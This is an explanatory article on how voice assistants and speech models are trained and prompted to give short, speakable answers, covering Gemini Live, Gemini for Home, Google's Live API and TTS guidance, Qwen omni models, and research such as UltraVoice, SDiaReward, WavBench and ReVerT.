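Google moved Gemini Live to an improved Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio in December 2025, according to Android Central's *Google's upgraded Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio model makes AI more conversational*. It moved Gemini Live to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. Li (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking followed in September.

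Google describes these updates mostly in terms of speed, reasoning and sound. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, the new model starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, down from more than a second for Gemini 3.8 Live. With more thinking time, it scores 79.6 percent on Tau Voice v2, a test of voice agents on complex tasks, up from 65.1 percent. Neither figure measures whether the wording suits a listener, for example whether a reply lists too many options to follow by ear.

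Google also calls the conversations more natural, which could refer to the voice, the rhythm or the choice of words. It is more specific about its translation model, which it says uses more everyday phrasing. Google doesn't explain in the announcement how it trained Gemini 4 Live to speak conversationally, or whether the people who rated its answers heard them. OpenAI hasn't disclosed much about training either, but it has published examples of good and bad spoken answers and said it trained GPT-Live to paraphrase text.

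*Not the Same Protector* found that Gemini gave short voice answers, so Gemini Live doesn't seem to be as wordy as Advanced Voice, but versions differ. In the developer thread *New native live model is SO much better than previous model*, Benjamin Hughes compared the December 2025 native audio model with its predecessor, using each as a strict examiner of code. He found that the new one followed instructions much better and spoke in short sentences, but felt more robotic than the "upbeat, bubbly and talkative" older one. This is one person's impression of an unusual task, but it suggests that developers should listen to their agents again after each model change, even if the prompt stays the same.

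### Shorter and longer answers on home speakers

Google is replacing Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays with Gemini for Home. The new assistant's basic features are free, but Gemini Live on these devices requires a subscription, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

The basic assistant's long replies were a known problem. On March 17, 2026, Google announced in its release notes that it had shortened responses about alarms, timers, notes, lists and calendars. The assistant would now say "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM". Android Authority's *Google Home is finally cleaning up its act* (2026) presented the update as a response to some of users' biggest complaints. Android Central's *Google's Gemini for Home is finally useful enough* described the earlier replies as padded and overly polite, and doubted that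 the improvement would last.

The new reply is only three words shorter, but someone who sets several alarms and timers a day hears such replies often. Confirmations are also the easiest answers to shorten, because the user already knows what they asked for and mainly needs to hear the time in case the assistant misheard it.

Ten weeks later, Google made other answers longer. On May 27, it announced more complete responses to questions about general knowledge, weather and sports, so that users would get "all the key information up front". One of its sample questions was whether dogs can eat watermelon, where a bare "yes" would leave out the advice to remove the seeds and rind. Google had upgraded the assistant to Gemini 3.1 earlier that month, but it doesn't say in the notes whether the longer answers came from the new model, a changed prompt or something else. It also gives no word counts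 or results from listeners there.

The two changes are compatible. OpenAI similarly advises varying the length of gpt-realtime-2's answers with the kind of request. Google's May update also made long answers easier to cut short, because a user playing music could now say "stop" to silence the assistant without stopping the music.

News works well as a spoken list. In June 2026, Google replaced fixed news broadcasts with summaries that users can ask about, and suggested the follow-up "Tell me more about the second story." Listeners can pick a story by its position without remembering its headline, and the assistant doesn't have to give every detail at the start.

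Devices with screens can show some details instead of speaking them. Since June, smart displays have shown hourly forecasts alongside the spoken weather. Web addresses are also better shown than spoken, and a November 2026 update added sources for web answers on supported displays, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026).

Google is extending this to Search Live, its spoken search feature. Google says Gemini 4 Live will generate text and visuals there to accompany the audio. Its examples include product comparisons and step-by-step instructions, which are both hard to follow by ear. In the announcement, Google doesn't say whether the spoken part becomes fuller when the user can't look at the screen.

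### Google's instructions for voice developers

Developers reach the same family of models through the Live API, an interface for building voice agents. Google's *Live API best practices* recommends dividing the system instructions into three parts, in this order:

1. *Persona:* the agent's name, role and characteristics. A developer who wants a particular accent should also specify the language.
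2. *Conversational rules:* what the agent should do, in the order it should do it. Google distinguishes steps that happen once, such as taking a customer's name, from loops, such as discussing products for as long as the customer likes.
3. *Guardrails:* what the agent should avoid, with examples of what to do in particular situations.

If the agent still isn't precise enough, Google suggests adding "unmistakably" to an instruction. Deepgram advises enforcing rules in code, but this is harder with native audio, so developers depend more on the wording of the prompt.

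The guide has no rule about Markdown, lists, tables or symbols. It mentions length only in a sample prompt for Laura, a career coach from Brooklyn, who should keep her responses short, "progressively disclose more information if the client requests it," and avoid repeating what the client has said. The prompt is close to the advice from Cho and colleagues to give a few steps and then offer more, but it sets no sentence limit that a developer could check by counting.

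Other parts of the sample prompt could work against short, clear answers. Google tells Laura to use statistics and research as much as possible. It sensibly asks her to work them into the conversation as general facts, but even a brief reply would be hard to follow if it contained four percentages. Google also tells her to share the list of open appointments and ask which one the client prefers. If the calendar returned 20 openings, an agent that followed this literally would recite them all. Deepgram's sample prompt avoids this by limiting the offer to two or three.

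The lack of a formatting rule is weak evidence that Google doesn't expect developers to need one. LiveKit's advice and OpenAI's starter prompt for GPT-Live support the same conclusion. Google's sample prompt uses bold labels and numbered steps, so Google apparently isn't worried that the agent will imitate them.

But the omission doesn't show why a rule might be unnecessary. Google may have trained written structure out of the model or added its own hidden instructions, or the people who wrote the guide may not have considered the question. The omission also doesn't rule out the problem. An audio model that never says "asterisk" could still announce "number one" and "number two" through a long answer, or read a table row by row. Developers can test for this by asking their own agent for a price comparison, preferably several turns into a conversation.

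#### What a long answer costs

Google's billing gives developers a reason to keep answers short. The Live API stores the conversation as audio, at about 25 tokens per second, and charges on every turn for everything still in memory. A one-minute answer would add about 1,500 tokens to the bill for each later turn, compared with 375 for a 15-second answer.

Developers can limit this by discarding older audio. In Google's example, the system starts removing audio once the conversation reaches 25,000 tokens and uses a window of 8,000 tokens, a little over five minutes of sound. An agent that talks too much would fill that window sooner and might lose the record of which options it had already offered.

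Storing the conversation history as audio probably helps with style because it contains no asterisks for the model to copy, although the model could still pick up its own habit of giving long answers.

### Sending text to a separate Google voice

Instead of using native audio, developers can have a text model compose the answer and send it to one of Google's text-to-speech models, so they can check or change the words before anyone hears them. The September 2026 version of Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* recommends the Live API for unstructured conversation and text-to-speech for exact recitation, such as audiobooks. But it also recommends the speech model Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS for cascaded voice agents.

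This design has become more practical during 2026. In May, Google's speech models couldn't stream, so a caller would have had to wait for the full audio of a reply. The September documentation includes streaming, which lets playback begin before the model finishes generating the audio.

It also brings back the Markdown problem, because Gemini 3.8 TTS treats the text it receives as a verbatim transcript. The Home Assistant user whose Google text model kept writing asterisks would still need a prompt or filter to remove them. Google doesn't document whether the speech model would pronounce a stray asterisk, skip it or treat it as emphasis.

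Some Markdown characters also have a different meaning in this engine. In a two-speaker dialogue, a phrase between vertical bars is a listener's reaction, such as "oh really?", which the second voice says during the first speaker's turn. Markdown tables use the same character to separate cells. If a developer turned a document into a podcast without removing its tables, the second voice might interrupt the first with the contents of a cell, such as "train" or "twelve dollars and fifty cents". Capital letters add stress, so a heading in all capitals could sound oddly forceful.

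The easiest solution is to ask the text model for speakable text. In one of Google's examples, a developer asks for a transcript of about 100 words that sounds like a clip from a podcast by two excited reptile experts. That prompt sets the length and the spoken register before the text reaches the speech model.

Google also recommends writing hesitations such as "oh uh yeah" into the transcript to make it sound natural. This might suit the podcast, but it would be irritating from an agent reading out a bank balance. For long agent responses, Google recommends splitting them into shorter turns rather than adding stronger style instructions. But if the agent speaks those turns without waiting for the user in between, the listener has just as much to take in.

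### Style directions read aloud

Google's speech models can also read out text that the developer meant as an instruction. They are language models, so developers can describe the delivery they want in ordinary words, such as "Say cheerfully: Have a wonderful day!" The May 2026 version of Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* warns that, with a vague prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview may read the style instructions and "director's notes" aloud. The system may also reject the request.

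LiveKit explains the cause in its guide to the model. A conventional speech engine treats everything it receives as text to speak, but Gemini interprets the whole prompt and has to separate the directions from the words to be spoken. This can be difficult even in a carefully organized prompt. Google's longest sample describes a radio host called Jaz, a London studio, an accent and a style of delivery before the script. Markdown headings label each part, and the model should speak only the words under the heading "TRANSCRIPT".

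Google's remedy for Gemini 3.1 is to begin the prompt with a clear instruction to synthesize speech and to label where the spoken text starts. Both steps help the model interpret the prompt correctly, but it still has to distinguish the label from the text to be spoken. A script can also contain a line that looks like a direction, such as a doctor in an audiobook telling a patient to "speak slowly."

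Gemini 3.8 TTS uses separate fields instead. In simplified form, the change looks like this:

```
Gemini 3.1
  Prompt:  Say cheerfully: Have a wonderful day!

Gemini 3.8
  Text:    Have a wonderful day!
  Style:   cheerful and friendly
```

When the developer's software sends text and style in separate fields, the model no longer has to infer which words to speak. The doctor's line goes in the text field, and any advice about pace goes in the style field. Brief sounds such as sighs and coughs stay in the text, inside angle brackets, because they must come at a particular word.

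Developers who upgrade to Gemini 3.8 have to change their prompts. If they send the old combined line as text, the model will presumably read "Say cheerfully" aloud every time, whereas Gemini 3.1 would usually have treated it as an instruction. Similarly, if a text model writes a podcast script with "Liam:" at the start of a line, the developer's code has to move the name out of the text before sending it.

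Google also found that long character descriptions carried over from older prompts are the most common cause of a voice drifting between replies. It now recommends designing the voice once, reusing it, and leaving the style field empty for most requests. This leaves fewer style instructions that could be read aloud, but it doesn't remove Markdown, because the asterisks in a chat model's answer are part of the text field.

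## Open speech models trained on spoken-style answers

OpenAI and Google have published little about how they trained their voice models to word answers. More is known about models from researchers who release their data and methods. Most of these researchers take typed questions and answers, rewrite them to suit speech, and turn them into audio with a speech synthesizer, so the model trains on synthetic conversations. Another language model usually does the rewriting, and the trained model learns that model's version of spoken style.

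### From typed text to spoken training data

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *UltraVoice* each step of making a dataset of spoken-style answers. They started with UltraChat, a large collection of English text dialogues, and mostly used questions about the world and requests to create something, because these were short and made sense without other documents. They then removed dialogues with web addresses, academic citations or long quotations, which left about 200,000 question-answer pairs.

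Next, GPT-4o wrote instructions about delivery, such as a request for a joyful tone, and new answers to match. Tu and colleagues also made changes to help the speech synthesizer, following the method of LLaMA-Omni, a 2024 speech model. These included writing numbers as words and rephrasing questions about code so that they would get answers in ordinary spoken language. LLaMA-Omni's own dataset, InstructS2S-200K, has roughly 200,000 spoken requests and answers.

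Both changes have drawbacks. The example for numbers turns "123" into "one two three". Like Vapi's digit-by-digit reading, this doesn't suit every number. Rephrasing requests for code keeps brackets and indentation out of the training data, but users will still ask for code, and a model trained without good spoken replies to such requests may fall back on what it learned from text.

The team then turned the text into audio. The questions are in many voices, some with background noise, and the answers are all in one voice. Finally, the team transcribed every recording with the speech recognizer Whisper and kept only those that were under 30 seconds long and whose transcripts differed from the original text by less than 20 percent of characters.

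The time limit probably affects the spoken style more than the team intended. At 150 words a minute, 30 seconds is about 75 words, so the model is never trained on a long answer. The filter removes long answers instead of shortening them, so questions that need long answers also become rarer in the data. The transcript check does little to keep symbols out. Ten unspoken asterisks in a 200-character answer would add at most 5 percentage points to the error rate, so the answer could easily pass.

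The finished dataset has 100,770 dialogues and 833 hours of audio. About 16,000 of the dialogues are general questions and answers with no instruction about delivery, and these last 21 seconds on average, including the question. They come from VoiceAssistant-400K, a dataset used to train the speech model Mini-Omni. The team first had to delete phrases such as "I'm mini omni", which could have led the new models to introduce themselves by the wrong name. A habit of answering in lists can also pass from one model to the next through training data.

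Tu and colleagues trained four existing speech models on UltraVoice. The models improved by 15 to 40 percentage points at following instructions about emotion, speed, volume and accent, and they also improved on a general test of spoken dialogue. The team mainly studied how a model says something rather than which words it chooses, and the main results don't include a count of symbols or a rating of whether the answers were too long.

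Zhao and colleagues used the requests from InstructS2S-200K differently for their Japanese model. They had the model write several answers to each request, and a larger text model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it suited speech. They kept a request only if its best answer scored at least 90, and paired that answer with a rejected one that scored less than two-thirds as much. An advantage of this method is that the model learns from answers it can already produce, but what counts as good speech still depends on a text model's scores.

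### How Qwen's models learn what to say

Alibaba's Qwen family of AI models includes several "omni" models that accept text, images, audio and video. Anyone can download Qwen3-Omni, while the newer Qwen3.5-Omni is available through an online service. Each model has two main parts: the Thinker, a language model that writes the answer as text, and the Talker, which turns the answer into speech as the Thinker writes it.

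The Talker receives more of the conversation's context than an ordinary speech engine does, so it can adjust its tone to what came before. But the Thinker produces the words, so if it writes a bulleted list, the Talker still has to turn that list into speech.

*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes preference training that makes the Talker's speech more reliable. The training data pairs a good and a bad recording of the same answer text for the same request, so it doesn't teach the Talker to prefer one wording over another. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes similar training with speech in several languages. Cho's listeners, by contrast, chose between differently worded answers.

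The wording of Qwen3.5-Omni's answers depends on how Qwen trains the Thinker. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the Thinker gave noticeably worse answers to spoken questions than to typed ones. To close the gap, Qwen trained it to answer each spoken question with the answer it had given to the typed version.

Training the model to answer spoken questions as it answers typed ones is a sensible way to make spoken answers more accurate, but it could also make them sound more written. If the model answers a typed question about the airport with a table, it learns to answer the spoken question with a table too. Qwen could avoid this by asking for speakable text when it collects the typed answers, or by cleaning them afterwards, but it mentions neither in its account of this step. Its stated aim is for the model to behave consistently across typed and spoken questions, but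 a listener often needs a different answer from a reader.

A later stage of training deals with problems in long conversations, such as switching languages unexpectedly, changing personality and forgetting instructions. Forgetting instructions matters for formatting because developers have found that models can start using Markdown again after a few turns. Qwen doesn't list formatting or excessive length among the problems it tried to fix.

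*Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026) is more explicit. Qwen now rewards the Thinker for "natural responses to spoken queries", along with accuracy, stable language and other qualities. One is consistency between answers to typed and spoken questions, which could work against natural speech if the typed answer is full of headings. In its description of the rewards, Qwen doesn't explain what counts as natural or who judges it.

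The published results don't show whether the new reward worked. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored slightly lower than its predecessor on two tests of spoken conversation, VoiceBench (91.6 against 92.9) and WildSpeech (74.3 against 75.7). Qwen ran both tests on the model's text output. VoiceBench mainly tests content, so a model could become more pleasant to listen to without scoring higher.

The Thinker can also write too much for a listener without using any Markdown. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) compares the small version of Qwen2.5-Omni with the paper's own model, which speaks only its conclusions and a short phrase such as "after calculating". Qwen2.5-Omni worked through a problem aloud, so the user had to listen to all of its reasoning.

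### Why trained models still need a prompt

A model trained on speech still needs instructions on how to talk. Qwen (2025) announced in December that developers could fully customize the system prompt of an updated Qwen3-Omni, including the model's personality and how colloquial it should sound. From Qwen3.5-Omni onward, the Talker has a separate prompt that describes the voice, but this affects only the delivery.

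In its prompt for step-by-step explanations, Amazon also still tells Nova 2 Sonic to avoid formatted lists. In the Japanese experiment, training alone barely shortened the answers or reduced the number of characters that can't be spoken. Most of the improvement on both measures came from adding a prompt.

Training may teach both written and spoken styles, and leave the prompt to select one, because the same model often has to write as well as talk. Qwen's Thinker, for example, also writes code and office documents, where headings and tables are useful. A model that always used a spoken style would do these jobs worse. The disadvantage is that the spoken style then depends on an instruction that the model can stop following.

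Zhao and colleagues found some support for the idea that spoken and written styles can share most of a model. A model adjusted mainly in its attention mechanism, across all layers, scored 3.44 out of 5 on spoken answers and 3.78 on written ones. Retraining the top four layers instead gave scores of 3.38 and 3.61. Zhao and colleagues suggest that changing style doesn't require changing the model's knowledge. The difference on spoken answers is tiny for a test of 34 requests, so the written scores are the stronger evidence.

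### SDiaReward: teaching a model to judge conversation

Preference training requires a judgment about which answer is better. For SpeechPref, Cho and colleagues paid people to listen to 20,000 pairs of answers. For *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead built 13,356 pairs of spoken dialogues, deciding in advance which version was better, and trained a reward model on most of them. There are two kinds of pairs, each aimed at a different fault.

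The two versions in each of the 10,856 *modality* pairs have the same words, but one is a recording of people talking and the other is synthetic speech. The human version always counts as better. Most of the recordings are podcasts and interviews from YouTube, and the rest are acted scenes and studio dialogues.

The 2,500 *colloquialness* pairs differ in wording. Five language models each wrote two conversations between a user and an assistant on each of 250 topics, in a written style. Language models then rewrote every conversation as casual speech. The same synthesizer voiced both versions so that sound quality wouldn't affect the reward model's choice. The casual version always counts as better.

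The reward model starts from Qwen2.5-Omni and gives each dialogue a score. A short instruction tells it whether to judge sound or wording. Lu and colleagues trained it with the loss that Cho and colleagues used, plus a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \lambda\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

Here *r*<sup>+</sup> is the score of the better dialogue, *r*<sup>−</sup> is that of the worse one, and λ is 0.01. The first term is the same for scores of 5 and 4 as for 0.5 and −0.5, so all the scores can drift upward during training. The second term keeps them centered near zero by adding 0.81 to the loss for 5 and 4 but nothing for 0.5 and −0.5. With the second term, the average score of the better dialogues fell from about 5 to about 0.3, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 95.4 to 96.7 percent.

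The table shows how often each judge picked the version labeled as better, in percent. Guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Colloquialness | Modality |
|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward 7B | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| SDiaReward 3B | 92.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 98.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 97.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.2 | 51.9 |

SDiaReward was far better than the general-purpose judges at telling human speech from synthetic speech. It was 91 to 98 percent accurate on three synthesizers that weren't in its training data. It got every YouTube pair right, though leftover background noise may have revealed the answers. But it also scored 92 percent on the studio recordings, where noise is a less likely clue.

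A specially trained judge seems unnecessary for wording. Gemini and GPT-4o Audio did slightly better than SDiaReward without training on these pairs, although the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and SDiaReward 7B is only four of the 250 test pairs. Training helped the small Qwen model, which had scored at about chance before. A developer with access to a strong general model could use it to judge wording and use a specialized model only for sound.

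These high scores don't show that the judges can predict what listeners like, because a judge could get most pairs right by looking for fillers such as "um" and "uh". The prompt for the general judges defines colloquialness partly by these fillers, and the rewriting prompt included an instruction to add them. A system that transcribed the speech and had GPT-4o judge the transcript scored only 75.2 percent, possibly because speech recognizers tend to leave fillers out. Lu and colleagues had to guard against this when transcribing their own recordings.

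The SDiaReward team also had three people judge each of 75 pairs. On average, the judges agreed with the labels 83.5 percent of the time, but only 76.7 percent for the 20 pairs chosen at random. The results don't separate sound from wording, so it's unclear how many people preferred the casual rewrites. The team did not use SDiaReward to train a voice assistant, leaving that for future work.

### WavBench: correct answers and conversational ones

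*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test whether models' answers are both casual and correct. It uses 7,662 spoken requests covering code, creative writing, following instructions, logic, math, general questions and safety, divided into an easier Basic set and a harder Pro set. Another part of the benchmark tests how well models recognize and produce emotions, accents and other features of sound.

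The team adapted the requests from existing text benchmarks. The model Qwen3-Max set each question in a scene, such as a chat in a coffee shop, and put formulas into words. Answers to coding questions explain the logic instead of dictating the code, and answers to multiple-choice questions go through the options in sentences. Five people then checked 11,000 samples for errors and leftover formatting.

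The team also removed requests with long blocks of code and requests for a fixed format, such as a Markdown table. WavBench, like the study by Cho and colleagues, therefore doesn't test how a model responds when a user asks aloud for a table.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview compares each reply with a model answer and gives it one of three scores:

- 1 if the reply is wrong, doesn't follow the instructions, or helps with a harmful request.
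- 3 if it's correct but stiff or too formal.
- 5 if it's correct and conversational.

To get a 5, a reply must use everyday words and short, simple sentences, have a tone that suits the situation, and interact with the user, for example by asking a rhetorical question or making a suggestion. "The answer is correct based on the calculation" is stiff, while "You got it! The calculation is spot on" is conversational.

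The table gives the results for the Basic and Pro sets, rounded to whole numbers:

| Subject | GPT-4o Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Kimi-Audio | MiMo-Audio | Step-Audio-2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 58 / 54 | 53 / 40 | 41 / 30 | 42 / 29 | 37 / 31 |
| Creative writing | 71 / 63 | 57 / 48 | 42 / 32 | 45 / 43 | 47 / 35 |
| Instructions | 67 / 58 | 57 / 43 | 44 / 30 | 34 / 36 | 37 / 29 |
| Logic | 67 / 43 | 52 / 33 | 51 / 26 | 50 / 28 | 49 / 26 |
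| Math | 62 / 50 | 51 / 39 | 41 / 27 | 39 / 26 | 30 / 22 |
| General questions | 76 / 73 | 58 / 51 | 49 / 43 | 49 / 41 | 49 / 41 |
| Safety | 81 / 68 | 60 / 60 | 59 / 56 | 63 / 56 | 60 / 52 |

GPT-4o Audio scored highest in every row, and Qwen3-Omni was usually the best of the four open models. All five are older than the current voice models from OpenAI, Google and Qwen, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The drop in scores on harder questions is more useful because it shows how much the benchmark depends on correct answers.

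Li and colleagues don't explain how they converted ratings of 1, 3 and 5 into these figures. The lowest figure is 22.4, which would fit multiplying the average rating by 20. On that scale, a model that failed every request would score 20. A model that was always correct but always stiff would score 60, and so would one that gave perfect answers half the time and wrong answers the other half.

If that conversion is right, the scores give a rough range for how often a model failed. GPT-4o Audio's score of 43 on hard logic would mean that it got between 44 and 72 percent of those requests wrong, depending on how conversational its correct answers were. Wrong answers may account for most of the drop on hard problems, though Li and colleagues describe the low scores partly as a failure to explain complicated reasoning naturally. On easy general questions, GPT-4o Audio's score of 76 would mean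 that between 39 and 70 percent of its replies were both correct and conversational. Separate figures for each rating would be much easier to interpret.

### Fillers and forced casualness

A text model that rewrites an answer as speech may produce a caricature. SDiaReward's rewriting prompt asks for fragments, repetition, hesitation, self-correction, and interjections such as "wow" and "hey". Someone who followed it closely might turn the airport answer into this:

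```
Oh, yeah, so, um, the train? That's like thirty-five minutes.
And it's, uh, twelve fifty. Or, I mean, you could get a taxi,
that's twenty-five... but, wow, forty-eight dollars!
```

The answer has no symbols and doesn't sound like a document. But it's longer than it needs to be, because the prompt requires every piece of information to stay and the fillers add words without helping the listener choose. A friend might talk like this, but the hesitation is fake when it comes from a machine that already has the timetable.

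Lu and colleagues tried to limit fillers by telling the models to use them "naturally and sparsely", but they still describe more frequent use of words such as "yeah", "oh" and "uh" as a key characteristic of the rewritten dialogues. The models rewrote the assistant's lines in the same way as the user's, although people may not want an assistant to hesitate as much as they do.

The team also had many hours of real conversation that could have shown how people choose their words. But the two sides of each modality pair have identical wording, so the reward model can't learn from these pairs to prefer spoken phrasing to written phrasing. It learns which wording to prefer only from dialogues that language models wrote and rewrote. Podcasts would also have been an imperfect guide, since two people chatting for an audience have different aims from an assistant giving directions.

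WavBench encourages a different kind of exaggeration. Its scoring prompt for coding questions favors rhetorical questions, suggestions and even trendy language, though it doesn't require "um". If Gemini applied this prompt strictly, "The train costs twelve dollars fifty" would score 3, and the same answer with a cheerful question at the end might score 5. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI told models not to add a follow-up question when answering a clear and discrete request. Training a model to do well on WavBench could make the model more tiresome to use.

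Zhao and colleagues found some direct evidence that too much casual material can harm a model. When they trained a model on a dataset of everyday small talk and put a lot of weight on imitating the preferred answers, it lost some of its ability to follow instructions. It did better when training put more weight on the contrast between a good spoken answer and a bad one. They concluded that learning this contrast matters more than copying the spoken answers.

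None of these experiments compared listeners' reactions to the same answer with and without fillers, so there's no good measure of how many fillers are too many. Cho's listeners liked a conversational tone, but those answers were generated with instructions to use simple, colloquial language and no instruction to hesitate.

A simpler safeguard is to have a person listen to the rewritten answers. The native speaker who checked the reference answers for the Japanese test also corrected any that didn't work as speech. Even so, Zhao and colleagues had to leave out two of the 36 tasks because the answers were still far too long after rewriting. Those two tasks were too complex for a short spoken answer.

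## Think-Verbalize-Speak: one model reasons, another words the speech

Cho and colleagues worried that a prompt with a rule for every aspect of speech might weaken a model's reasoning, and Woo and colleagues tested this in 2025. Language models tend to solve hard problems better with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they write out their working first. This working is often full of equations and numbered steps that would be unpleasant to hear, but a model that writes only speakable text may leave out some of the working it needs to get the answer right.

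Think-Verbalize-Speak divides the job among three models. A reasoning model solves the problem in whatever written form suits it, a verbalizer turns the solution into a few spoken sentences, and a speech engine reads them out. Woo and colleagues trained only the verbalizer. GPT-Live's delegation is similar, except that the voice model rewords the answer itself.

### Talking before the solution is finished

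The simplest verbalizer waits for the whole solution and then summarizes it. Woo and colleagues built one like this, which they call the sequential version, but it leaves the user in silence while the reasoning model works. Their other verbalizer, ReVerT (from "reasoning to verbal text"), starts earlier:

1. The reasoning model writes its solution, and ReVerT receives it in segments that end at line breaks.
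2. After each segment, ReVerT generates a single token, which means either "keep reading" or "start speaking".
3. If it starts speaking, it writes a short summary of the reasoning it hasn't yet covered, then a marker that ends the summary.
4. The summary goes to the speech engine, and ReVerT goes back to reading.

The reasoning model keeps working throughout. When its last segment arrives, the software makes ReVerT speak, whatever ReVerT would have chosen.

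In one of the test problems, a school has three classes of 20 students each, and half of all the students are boys and half are girls. The first class has 15 girls and the second has 12, and the task is to find how many boys are in the third. The table shows a shortened version of the reasoning and of ReVerT's answer. Woo and colleagues print only the finished answer, so the points where ReVerT speaks in the table are a guess.

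| Written reasoning | ReVerT's choice | Spoken sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Total students: 20 × 3 = 60 | Speak | There are 60 students. |
| Boys: 50/100 × 60 = 30. Girls: 50/100 × 60 = 30 | Speak | Half are boys, so that's 30 boys. |
| Class 1 has 15 girls. Class 2 has 12 girls | Keep reading | |
| 15 + 12 = 27 | Speak | The first two classes have 27 girls. |
| 30 − 27 = 3 | Speak | Taking 27 from 30 leaves 3 girls in the third class. |
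| 20 − 3 = 17 | Speak | So the third class has 17 boys. |

ReVerT's answer is correct and easy to say, but it mentions the 30 boys and not the 30 girls, so the listener has to work out where the second 30 came from. The sequential version, which had the whole solution available before producing any speech, gave both numbers. ReVerT may have summarized that step before it was clear that the number of girls would matter.

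Two other methods got this problem wrong. The reasoning model, when prompted to answer in speakable text, treated every class as having 10 boys and answered 7. A version fine-tuned on spoken answers put the number of boys in the school at 60 and answered 37, which is more than the class could hold.

### Solve, summarize, scatter

To train ReVerT, Woo and colleagues needed written reasoning with spoken summaries at the right points. No public dataset had this, so they used GPT-4.1 mini to make one. They started with 7,473 grade-school math problems from GSM8K and 4,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, each requiring facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

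*Solve:* the model answers the question step by step.

In the *Summarize* step, the model writes a speakable summary of the solution. Asking for everything at once gave poor results, so the researchers added one requirement at a time. The model first picked out the essential information, then arranged it to follow the order of the reasoning, then removed anything that repeated the question, and finally broke up long sentences and replaced difficult words.

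*Scatter* places each part of the summary directly after the reasoning it covers. The researchers labeled 16 examples by hand to show how this is done.

ReVerT then learns from the result with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{spoken}} \log p(x_i \mid Q, x_{<i}) \; - \sum_{i \in \text{reasoning}} \log p(\text{keep reading} \mid Q, x_{<i})$$

*Q* is the question, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the token at position *i*, and *p* is the probability ReVerT assigns to that token given everything before it. Training teaches ReVerT to predict the next word of the summary in the spoken parts, but only to keep reading in the reasoning. Because ReVerT doesn't have to learn to produce the reasoning, it can be fairly small. Training a version with 3 billion parameters took less than an hour on four graphics processors.

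### Accuracy and length

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoning model and included SciBench, a set of college-level science problems that ReVerT wasn't trained on. The last two columns are averages per GSM8K answer.

| Method | GSM8K correct | SciBench correct | Words | Non-vocalizable characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, read aloud | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 | 67 |
| Speech-friendly prompt | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 | 11 |
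| Speech-friendly fine-tuning | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 | 0.04 |
| Sequential verbalizer | 93.2% | 47.4% | 42 | 0.01 |
| ReVerT | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 84.5% | 21.0% | 102 | 0.78 |

ReVerT made the GSM8K answers less than a third as long without reducing accuracy. Fine-tuning made them just as short, but the model got almost a third of the problems wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni, a model trained to speak, was less accurate than ReVerT and more than twice as wordy.

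SciBench accuracy fell by about three and a half points with ReVerT, probably because the verbalizer left out or garbled something in the harder solutions. With a smaller verbalizer of half a billion parameters, accuracy fell to 42.1 percent on SciBench but only to 91.4 percent on GSM8K. Rewording a solution therefore seems to require some understanding of it.

Results with GPT-4o mini were similar. Its GSM8K accuracy was 94.8 percent with ordinary reasoning, 87.3 with the speech prompt and 94.7 with ReVerT. On SciBench, the three scores were 55.6, 34.5 and 53.3.

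GPT-4o mini also followed the speech prompt less well as the questions got harder. Its answers averaged 20 words on the Wikipedia questions, 73 on GSM8K and 214 on SciBench. Its SciBench answers averaged 54 non-vocalizable characters, while ReVerT's averaged about two and were 75 words long on average. A developer who tested the prompt only on easy questions would have thought it worked.

ReVerT also cut the median wait before the verbalizer began writing its first sentence, from 8.08 seconds with the sequential verbalizer to 2.72 seconds. Writing the first piece of speech took about another half second with either one. These times leave out speech recognition and audio generation, so a real user would wait longer. Woo and colleagues suggest filling the wait with a phrase such as "Let me think". A model with only a speech prompt can start talking in about half a second, which is an advantage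 for the many questions that don't need step-by-step reasoning.

### What listeners thought

Woo and colleagues also had people listen to answers to 60 questions, 20 from each dataset, with three raters per answer. The raters scored the wording from 1 to 5 and had instructions to ignore the quality of the voice. The table gives the GSM8K rating first and the SciBench rating second:

| Method | Natural | Concise | Understandable | Overall |
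|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 4.55 / 4.25 | 3.72 / 3.10 | 4.48 / 3.75 | 4.28 / 4.08 |
| Speech-friendly prompt | 4.32 / 4.20 | 3.67 / 3.02 | 4.52 / 3.90 | 4.17 / 4.03 |
| Speech-friendly fine-tuning | 4.62 / 4.23 | 4.33 / 4.00 | 4.52 / 3.80 | 4.33 / 4.10 |
| Sequential verbalizer | 4.62 / 4.40 | 4.40 / 4.02 | 4.55 / 3.82 | 4.37 / 4.28 |
| ReVerT | 4.58 / 4.45 | 4.45 / 4.07 | 4.23 / 3.87 | 4.23 / 4.28 |
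| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.40 / 4.00 | 3.50 / 3.48 | 3.72 / 3.70 | 3.50 / 3.93 |

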